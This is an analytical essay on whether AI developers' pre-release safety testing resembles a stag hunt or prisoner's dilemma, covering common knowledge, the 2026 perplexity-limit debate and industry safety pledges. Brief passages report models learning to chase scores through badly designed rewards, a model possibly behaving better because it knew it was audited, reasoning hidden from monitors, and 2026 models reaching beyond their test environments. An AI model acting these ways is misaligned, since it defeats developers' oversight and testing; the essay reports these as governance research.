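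The experiments give less reason to expect thorough testing. A developer that decides to test must also decide how long to test, much as players in the game chose how much effort to make. In the large groups, players all gradually lowered their effort towards the lowest level anyone had chosen, rather than splitting into those who worked and those who shirked. Developers could likewise all keep testing while each cut back its tests to match the least careful developer.

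### When skipping pays even if others test

If c rises from 9 to 12, perhaps because many more customers would move to whichever company launched first, a developer whose rival tests gets 12 by skipping and 10 by testing. If the rival skips, the developer gets 4 by skipping and 2 by testing. Skipping is better by 2 points either way, so both developers skip and get 4 each, although each would have got 10 if both had tested.

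This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the developers play it only once, trust no longer helps, because a developer that is certain its rival will test still does better by skipping its own tests. The threshold formula doesn't apply, since a is no longer greater than c.

One solution is to make skipping less profitable. If a developer that skipped while its rival tested lost 3 points through fines, blame or cancelled contracts, c would fall back to 9 and the game would be a stag hunt again. A social norm in Bicchieri's sense could do this if the blame were severe enough. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from launching early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market forces make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

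Repeated releases can also give developers a reason to test. Suppose each developer tests every new model until the other skips testing, and then stops testing permanently. A developer that skips first gains 2 points on the current release (12 rather than 10) but loses 6 on every later one (4 rather than 10). Whether skipping is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight the developer gives to a payoff one release from now relative to the same payoff today. The discounted later losses total 6δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain of 2 when δ is at least 0.25.

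A developer doesn't have to be very patient to meet that condition. But meeting it means only that two developers already testing this way can continue, not that they will start. If each expects the other to always skip testing, its best response is to always skip too. Askell and colleagues cite the observation that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may be more like a stag hunt, and the example supports this. Suppose each developer chooses between "test until the other skips" and "always skip", and payoffs are added up over all releases. With a discount factor of 0.5, the totals are a = 20, b = 6, c = 16 and d = 8, which make a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 1/3.

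| Discount factor | Trust threshold in the repeated game |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 4% |

Trust therefore matters again once the game repeats, and developers need less of it if they care about later releases. For this reason, Askell and colleagues think one-shot games make the problem look harder than it is.

Their argument is weaker if AI progress is very fast, as they acknowledge in a footnote. A developer gives little weight to later releases if it expects the current one to settle who wins. If it thinks there is an 80% chance of that, its discount factor is at most 0.2, and the threat of retaliation no longer deters it. Retaliation also has to come soon after the breach, so it works less well if rivals are slow to notice skipped tests.

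If developers retaliate permanently, a single misunderstanding ends cooperation for good. For instance, a developer might wrongly conclude from a short system card that its rival had skipped important tests. Askell and colleagues therefore see strategic value in some forgiveness, which can stop one error from starting a cycle of distrust. But the more forgiving a developer is, the less its rival has to fear from skipping tests on purpose.

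### Which game developers are in

The kind of game depends on whether a developer does better by testing or by skipping when its rival tests, and on which is better when its rival skips.

| | If the rival skips, skipping is better (d > b) | If the rival skips, testing is better (b > d) |
|---|---|---|
| If the rival tests, testing is better (a > c) | Stag hunt | Testing always pays |
| If the rival tests, skipping is better (c > a) | Prisoner's dilemma, provided that a > d | Chicken |

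In a game of chicken, each developer would like to skip testing while the other tests, but would rather test than have both skip. Developers might have these preferences if one careful company were enough to reassure the public. Trust then discourages testing, because a developer that is confident its rival will test has less reason to do so.

Commentators usually choose the prisoner's dilemma, but the game is one only if each company would race even when it knew that the others were holding back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because AI may be safer if everyone slows down, while a company that slows down alone risks defeat. Those two conditions (a > d and d > b) also hold in a stag hunt.

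Public statements from the industry also don't show what a company would do if its rivals had already slowed down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies say that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is evidence that d is greater than b. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This suggests that a is greater than d.

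These statements are also about the pace of AI development, and slowing that down is a much bigger sacrifice than a few weeks of testing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on game theory, classes races for greater capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This classification is a reasonable starting point for tests that take little time, though it is not a measurement.

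There is little evidence about how much a developer loses by being cautious alone. One example comes from CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview transcript from the Council on Foreign Relations. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company delayed its first Claude model by about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences". Nobody can check what an earlier launch would have earned, and Amodei was describing his own company's restraint. Still, the delay did not stop Anthropic from becoming one of the leading developers.

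Askell and colleagues admit that being first may matter less than their argument assumes. A company that enters a market later can build on the leader's research and knows more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. Some researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that is true in AI, c is lower and b is higher than in a close race for first place, and companies have less reason to cut corners. Askell and colleagues therefore describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage.

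Developers act on the payoffs they expect, and those expectations may be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma used to justify racing to build artificial general intelligence, then disputes it, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. An executive who overestimates c could be in a stag hunt but behave as if it were a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, better information could do as much good as a penalty.

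Amodei hopes to change the payoffs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. If customers preferred the more carefully tested model, b would rise, and testing might be worthwhile whatever rivals did. But Amodei also argues that the industry now needs to slow down, so he apparently doesn't think competition on safety is enough.

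Better evidence would address the two comparisons directly. To compare b with d, researchers could look at how many customers a developer lost when it held a model back for testing and a rival launched first. Comparing a with c is harder, because it requires a case in which a developer could have gained by launching sooner and was confident that its rivals were testing. Researchers might find such a case in internal records of launch decisions.

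Seeing developers copy each other would not show whether they are in a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because copying makes sense in both. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that participants in a laboratory AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The two games differ when a developer thinks its current release will decide the race. In a stag hunt, it would still test if it trusted its rivals to test, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would skip testing.

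The same developer could also be in a stag hunt when it decides whether to test and in a prisoner's dilemma when it decides whether to act on the results. Routine tests take little time, so it may well prefer to run them as long as its rivals do. But if the tests reveal a fault that would take three months to fix, launching at once becomes much more profitable than waiting, even if every rival is still being careful.

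## Common knowledge and shared expectations

Two developers, Alpha and Beta, are each willing to test their models if the other does. As in the stag hunt above, each will test only if it is more than 2/3 sure that the other will. Each has learned that the other is willing, but Alpha doesn't know what Beta has learned. If Alpha thinks there is a 40% chance that Beta still doubts Alpha's willingness, it can be at most 60% sure that Beta will test, because a doubtful Beta would not. That is below 2/3, so Alpha skips its tests, and Beta may do the same for the same reason, even though each is right that the other is willing.

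### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's conventions require common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may suppose that the others expect the class to start on time. If one student then mentions the delay aloud, it becomes common knowledge. The students already knew about the delay, so they learn only that the others know about it too.

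Nobody can think through an endless chain of "I know that you know". Lewis answered that common knowledge usually rests on a public event, which gives everyone reason to believe the fact and to believe that the others have the same reason.

The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among those who defined common knowledge independently, published a mathematical definition in 1976. It amounts to making a list of situations, starting with the actual one and adding every situation that Alpha cannot rule out. The next step adds every situation that Beta could not rule out in any of those, and the process repeats for Alpha and Beta in turn until nothing new turns up. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation on the list. This standard is demanding because a fact can fail it even when Alpha and Beta both know it, for example if Alpha cannot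 rule out that Beta is unsure.

### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game that shows how much such doubts can matter. In a version with developers, Alpha and Beta are about to release similar models. There is a 10% chance that both models share a dangerous flaw, and only Alpha's tests can find it. If there is no flaw, each developer should ship regardless of what the other does. If there is one, each gains 1 point when both hold back, loses 2 points if it holds back alone, and gets nothing if it ships. With a flaw, a developer therefore does better by holding back only if it is more than 2/3 sure that the other will hold back too.

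When Alpha finds the flaw, its computer automatically sends Beta a message. Beta's computer confirms receipt, Alpha's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, which ends the exchange. The developers then decide separately, each knowing only how many messages its own computer sent.

1. If Alpha finds no flaw, it sends nothing and ships.
2. If Beta hears nothing, the chance that there is no flaw is 99.9%, so Beta ships.
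3. Suppose Alpha finds the flaw, sends its message and gets no confirmation. Either the message went astray (1%) or it arrived and the confirmation went astray (99% of 1%). The first is slightly likelier, at 50.3%, and in that case Beta has heard nothing and will ship. Alpha can be at most 49.7% sure that Beta will hold back, so Alpha ships.
4. Suppose Beta gets the message, confirms it and hears nothing more. By the same arithmetic, there is a 50.3% chance that Alpha never got the confirmation. Beta has just worked out that Alpha would then ship, so Beta ships too, although it knows about the flaw.

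The same reasoning applies at every later step. After an average exchange of 100 messages, both developers know about the flaw, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still ship. The flaw also does not meet Aumann's test for common knowledge, because a developer that has seen 100 messages cannot rule out that there were only 99, a developer in that position could not rule out 98, and the chain leads back to the case with no flaw.

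Rubinstein doubted that real people would behave like this after a long exchange. The result also depends on two features of the game that developers could change. The first is how much a developer loses by holding back alone. If that loss were smaller than the gain from holding back together, the trust threshold would be below 1/2, and Alpha could reasonably hold back in step 3 without any confirmation.

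The other is the endless confirming. Suppose the developers agree beforehand that Alpha will send one message and Beta won't reply. Alpha is then 99% sure that Beta has received it, far above the 2/3 it needs, so it can hold back, and Beta can hold back as soon as the message arrives. They fail to coordinate only in the 1% of cases where the message is lost. Agreeing on which message is final helps them more than sending more confirmations.

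### When a high shared belief is enough

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet explained in 1989 why the single message works. They replaced common knowledge with common p-belief, which means that everyone believes a fact with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. When p is close to 1, people can behave almost as they would with common knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such weaker accounts are also more plausible models of what people know.

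For developers in a stag hunt, p has to exceed the trust threshold. The easiest way to achieve this is through an event so public that anyone who notices it would find it hard to imagine the others missing it. After the single message arrives, Beta is certain that it arrived and Alpha is 99% sure, so the flaw is common 0.99-belief. In the endless exchange, the flaw never becomes common p-belief for any p much above 1/2, because there is always a last message, and its sender thinks it is about as likely to have been lost as to have arrived.

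A larger group needs a more conspicuous event. In the earlier case of five developers, each needs all four rivals to cooperate. If each has a 5% chance of missing an announcement, independently of the others, a developer that has heard it can be 81% sure that all four rivals have too. If each has a 15% chance of missing it, that falls to 52%, which is too low when the threshold is 2/3.

None of this helps in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where skipping pays whatever the rival does.

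### What a public signing can do

The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies exist largely to create common knowledge. The message at a coronation or a festival, he wrote, matters less than seeing everyone else receive it. He applied the same idea to advertising, including Apple's introduction of the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. The Macintosh was incompatible with other personal computers, so buyers had reason to care whether other people would buy one. Super Bowl viewers learned about the computer and knew that millions of others had too.

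Private assurances between developers don't create common knowledge. Five developers make ten pairs, and if each pair agreed by telephone, every developer would still be guessing about the six calls it wasn't on. Beta might trust Alpha completely and still release a model without the agreed testing, because it doesn't know what Alpha heard from the other three. If all five are instead asked to sign one public document together, each sees who signs and who refuses, and knows that the others see it too.

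Public statements can also create some common knowledge without a ceremony. When the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, each could assume that the others had read all four statements. But a signing makes only the signed text common knowledge. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that laboratories agreed under the White House accord "to establish standards and best practices". A laboratory can know that all the others agreed to this and still not know which tests a rival will run.

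### Choosing the same rule

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people settle on the same option when they cannot discuss it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two had no way to arrange it. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. People chose the booth because they expected others to think of it, even though it isn't an especially good place to meet. Economists call such an option a focal point.

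Developers can talk to one another, but they still have to settle on one threshold, one kind of test and one length of delay. There are hundreds of defensible combinations, and each developer will favour the one that suits its own models. Schelling argued that the two sides in the Second World War could have limited poison gas in many ways, for example to soldiers only or to defending forces only, but that without negotiating they could converge on "no gas" much more easily than on any of these. Similarly, "no outside users for thirty days after testing ends" is easier to converge on than "no outside users until the remaining risk is acceptable". The second rule fits the danger better, but each company would interpret it differently. A rule must also be visible to serve as a focal point, which counts against the unpublished federal testing framework.

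Simple rules can also miss their target. Legislators in California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations, a round number that is easy to agree on. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25, which is also a round number. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, now argues that training computation is a much weaker indicator of a model's abilities than it used to be.

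### OpenAI's proposal

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should converge on a different number, perplexity, to compare their models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* calls it the standard measure of next-word prediction.

Take a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

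loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both, and since loss is the logarithm of perplexity, a limit on one is a limit on the other. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, when it learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

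Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that they would also agree on ways to test models and to check one another's safety claims. The proposal therefore covers training as well as release, but developers would face the same problem of converging on a rule.

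Perplexity has advantages as a focal point. It puts a broad range of ability into one number, it doesn't max out as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before the riskier reinforcement-learning stage begins. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own results, although he acknowledged that they would help competitors see where the company stood. That makes the offer more believable than a statement of support.

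Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman describe perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

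A focal point isn't much use without a specific location, and the choice of location matters a great deal because models are improving so fast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, if two developers proposed limits that differed by 0.03, the limits would be about ten weeks of progress apart.

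On the same day as Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Both companies had publicly accepted the need for restraint, but OpenAI was proposing a limit on a score, while Anthropic was committing to a minimum delay.

### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

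The most serious problem is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心 presents the figures, which combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

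A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had equal losses, although their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

A perplexity limit would therefore slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of the slowdown from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal perplexity, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would be, and companies under a limit would presumably put more effort into reinforcement learning than the developers of these 19 models did.

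Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse than it is. It could change how training winds down, or add a second training objective, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. By contrast, it could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse model or lying. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was meant to raise the loss.

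Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, he compares four Claude models that went through post-training together. The stronger the pretrained model, the less misbehaviour automated audits found, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

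This is suggestive at best. Kaplan calls it preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being audited. The comparison also did not include a small model with extra reinforcement learning, which is the case he worries about. He concedes OpenAI's point that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor, but he expects monitoring models to improve as well.

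A more basic obstacle to a shared limit is that the two companies' loss figures are not on the same scale. Loss depends on the test text and on how a developer splits text into tokens, and OpenAI measured its models on its own code. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Claude Fable 5.2 a loss of 0.237, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index are only three points apart. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily by building one dataset for everybody.

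They are more concerned about what companies would do while the limit was in force. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes a similar concern to Anthropic. Developers could keep inventing better training methods without using them, and a company that then broke the limit could catch up with the old trend very quickly. In the testing game, the payoff c from defecting while others cooperate would grow the longer the limit lasted, so developers would need more and more trust to keep to it.

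Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measurements: a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and a company would wait some days before using a new model in its own research.

Limits on several measures would track the danger more closely than a limit on perplexity. But developers would have to agree on a level for each measure, and on what to do when a model reaches the limit on one but not another. Larsen and colleagues share many of Kaplan's doubts, but would still adopt the perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could amend a simple standard once they had one. Their argument is stronger if the main difficulty is getting developers to agree on any standard at all, but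 a bad first rule that was hard to replace would favor Kaplan's.

The choice of measure also affects companies differently. A limit on pretraining restricts a developer less if it is good at reinforcement learning, so each company has a reason to argue for the rule that suits it and to suspect its rivals of doing the same. OpenAI and Anthropic can now at least see each other's curves. By December 5, commentators were asking Google to publish its own. Otherwise, OpenAI and Anthropic would be setting a limit without knowing how close one of their strongest rivals already was to it.

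## Public pledges and what companies did afterwards

AI developers have signed four prominent pledges on how they release models: a set of deployment practices in 2022, commitments to the White House in 2023, commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a second White House accord in September 2026. Public signatures can encourage testing even without enforcement, because they make each developer more confident that its rivals will test.

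How much confidence a signature should add depends on how readily a company would sign if it had no intention of testing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will test, and needs to be more than 2/3 sure, as in the stag hunt above. Suppose also that 95% of companies that mean to test would sign, and so would 80% of those that don't, because signing is nearly free. When the rival signs, the developer should raise its estimate to

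0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

That estimate is still too low. It would rise above 2/3 only if companies that don't intend to test were less than half as likely to sign as companies that do. A vague promise won't deter companies that don't intend to test, because nobody can show that they broke it. A refusal to sign would be more informative, lowering the estimate to 20%.

This calculation assumes that the rival had already decided whether to test. A pledge could also change that decision, since a company that has promised to test would damage its reputation more by skipping the tests.

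### The deployment practices of 2022

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, wrote the earliest of the four pledges. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*, published on June 2, 2022, describes the practices as preliminary and applicable to any organisation that develops or deploys such models.

According to VentureBeat, the practices came under three headings: prohibiting misuse, mitigating unintentional harm, and collaborating with stakeholders. To mitigate harm, companies should evaluate their models comprehensively and document known weaknesses, but the recommendation did not specify doing so before release. To prevent misuse, they might require customers to apply for approval before using a model in a live product. This would restrict access, but it was one option listed alongside rate limits and content filters, and the practices included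 no plan for widening access in steps.

Anthropic, Google's cloud division and two university research centres endorsed the recommendations. VentureBeat's list of supporters did not include Microsoft or Meta. VentureBeat called the recommendations "rather abstract" and saw no real way to enforce them, even among the companies that had signed.

The practices were so vague that they were easy to sign and almost impossible to break. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public that November, nobody could have used them to judge whether the company had tested for long enough. Rivals could learn from the practices that three companies approved of evaluation, but not what any of them would do before its next launch.

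### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration, after about two months of talks. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is much more specific about testing. For every major public release within its scope, a company promised red-teaming by its own staff and by independent experts. The testers were to give significant attention to five areas:

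- biological, chemical and radiological risks;
- cyber capabilities;
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems;
- the ability of models to copy themselves;
- societal risks such as bias.

The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, with its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests.

The White House commitments on particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the text illustrated with GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this meant that a company that matched GPT-4 without surpassing it had not promised any tests. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model that the company itself had produced. The new wording covered companies that were catching up, but a developer could still exempt an update by saying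 that it was not more powerful overall.

The text also sets no minimum length of testing and no passing mark, and it doesn't require companies to hold back a model that fails or to release models in stages. The closest commitment to staged release is in the accompanying fact sheet, where the companies agreed that model weights should "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered" (quoted in De Waal and Davis, 2023, *Seven Leading AI Development Firms Agree to Conduct Principles*). This was mainly a promise to prevent theft, and Meta could sign it while planning to publish its weights for anyone to download.

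Diamond (2023), in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, reports that officials acknowledged some companies were already doing some of what they promised. Most already ran red-teaming in-house, but all seven had now agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. Officials admitted that they had no way to enforce this, but hoped other companies would see that they "also have an obligation" and join. In Bicchieri's terms, they were trying to create a normative expectation. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, but Elon Musk's xAI did not sign.

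### Scoring the signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept their promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as "external red-teaming", and checked them against material the companies had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

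The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The table gives the overall scores of the first seven signatories and their results on three testing indicators.

| Company | Overall score | Red-teaming in-house | Red-teaming by outsiders | Published safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
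| Google | 77% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inflection | 37% | No | No | No |

Seventeen months after the signing, three of the seven companies had published no adequate evidence of the outside testing that was supposed to be new. Among all 16 companies, eight had evidence of outside red-teaming and seven had evidence of in-house red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every area on the White House's list.

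Reporting was just as uneven. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attribute the reporting of capabilities to market forces, because capabilities help to sell a model.

A "no" in the table means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, so the company may have run the tests without disclosing them. The companies had never promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. They also made different kinds of products, and some of the promises made little sense for a company that mostly used other companies' models. But the scoring was generous in places, because a company could get a point for a constructive step even if it did something else that worked against the same commitment.

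Whether companies disclose their tests still affects whether testing becomes a norm. Rivals usually have little more information than the researchers had, so a company that keeps its tests secret can't use them to persuade other developers that it tests. Companies' own accounts of how they met their commitments are not a reliable substitute for disclosure. Wang and colleagues found that Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, although the commitment covered information beyond what companies made public.

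### From Bletchley to Seoul

Four developers made a more exact promise about testing at the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, agreeing to give government testers access to their systems before deployment. Such a promise is easy to check because it specifies who gets access and by when. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's institute that access.

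Sharing models with official testers later became more common. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all doing so in the United States and Britain by September 2025, though no regulation required it. Hersey sees this partly as an attempt to avoid strict rules. A company with that motive would test while regulation looked likely, whatever its rivals were doing, and might stop once regulation no longer looked likely.

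The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the strongest text of the four pledges. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at first, including xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more joined later. Two of China's leading developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main provisions. Each signatory promised to

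- assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it;
- lay down in advance what it would do if a model reached a threshold;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model "at all" if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

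The last of these is the only clause in any of the four pledges that obliges a company to withhold a model. It would also be the most expensive to honour, but each company sets its own threshold and can make the obligation as easy to meet as it likes. None of the four provisions requires a staged release, so a developer could satisfy them all and still release its model to everyone at once.

The signatories had also promised to publish safety frameworks setting all this out by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By late 2025, eight of the 20 still had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

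Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the other 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues say may be natural for a young field judged by standards drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their more damaging finding is that many commitments were too vague for anyone to predict what a company would decide, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

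The bigger problem for rival developers is that they cannot predict what a company will do when its model crosses a threshold. A framework that leaves this open gives them little reason to change their expectations. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks, and recommends that companies pay independent reviewers to find out.

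### Late and missing system cards

In 2025, three companies that had signed the Seoul commitments launched prominent models without a system card, and each launch led to an argument about what the company owed the public.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and made it available to free users of its chatbot within days. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, a Google product chief, told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model. She said it had not published a model card (Google's name for a system card) because the release was "experimental", and that it would publish one when the model became generally available. Google published the card on April 16 and a fuller account of the safety tests on April 28.

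Hersey reports that civil society groups saw this as a novel way of releasing models, and one that breached Google DeepMind's commitments. In August, 60 British parliamentarians made a similar accusation in an open letter. Google told *Time* that it was meeting the Seoul commitments and that outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it also said it had given the model to the UK's institute only after the release.

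Google's defence would be convincing for a real staged release, in which a small group tries a model while the developer prepares its final report. It is hard to accept for a model that anyone could use for free. If a developer can call such a widely available product "experimental", it can postpone its report for as long as it keeps the label.

OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no system card with GPT-4.1, which it released to software developers in April 2025. It said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. The 2023 White House commitments had left the same gap by covering only models more powerful than the frontier at the time. OpenAI may have been right about GPT-4.1, but it had a conflict of interest because it wanted to skip the report and also decided whether the model counted as a frontier model.

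The sharpest dispute concerned Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025 without a system card and described as the most capable model in the world. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing documentation reckless. Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems too, but said they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and record the results. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the launch.

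None of the three companies claimed that its testing was a private matter. Google said the usual practice did not apply yet, OpenAI said it did not apply to the model in question, and xAI's adviser insisted that the tests had taken place. Such excuses are weak evidence of a social norm. The criticism of xAI over Grok 4 is better evidence because it came from rivals' employees. However, Barak and Marks were speaking for themselves, and their employers stood to gain from xAI's embarrassment.

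These episodes are better evidence of a norm of testing than of a norm of prompt reporting. All three companies treated publication as something they could delay or skip, but nobody defended launching a frontier model without any tests.

### The White House accord of 2026

The fourth pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed a series of accidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the accord's wording with these accidents. President Trump signed it on September 29 with Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and the chief executives of Anthropic (Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang).

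webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers" that each company agreed to put in place:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do, and how well they are aligned, "during training and deployment", including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop models from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
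3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

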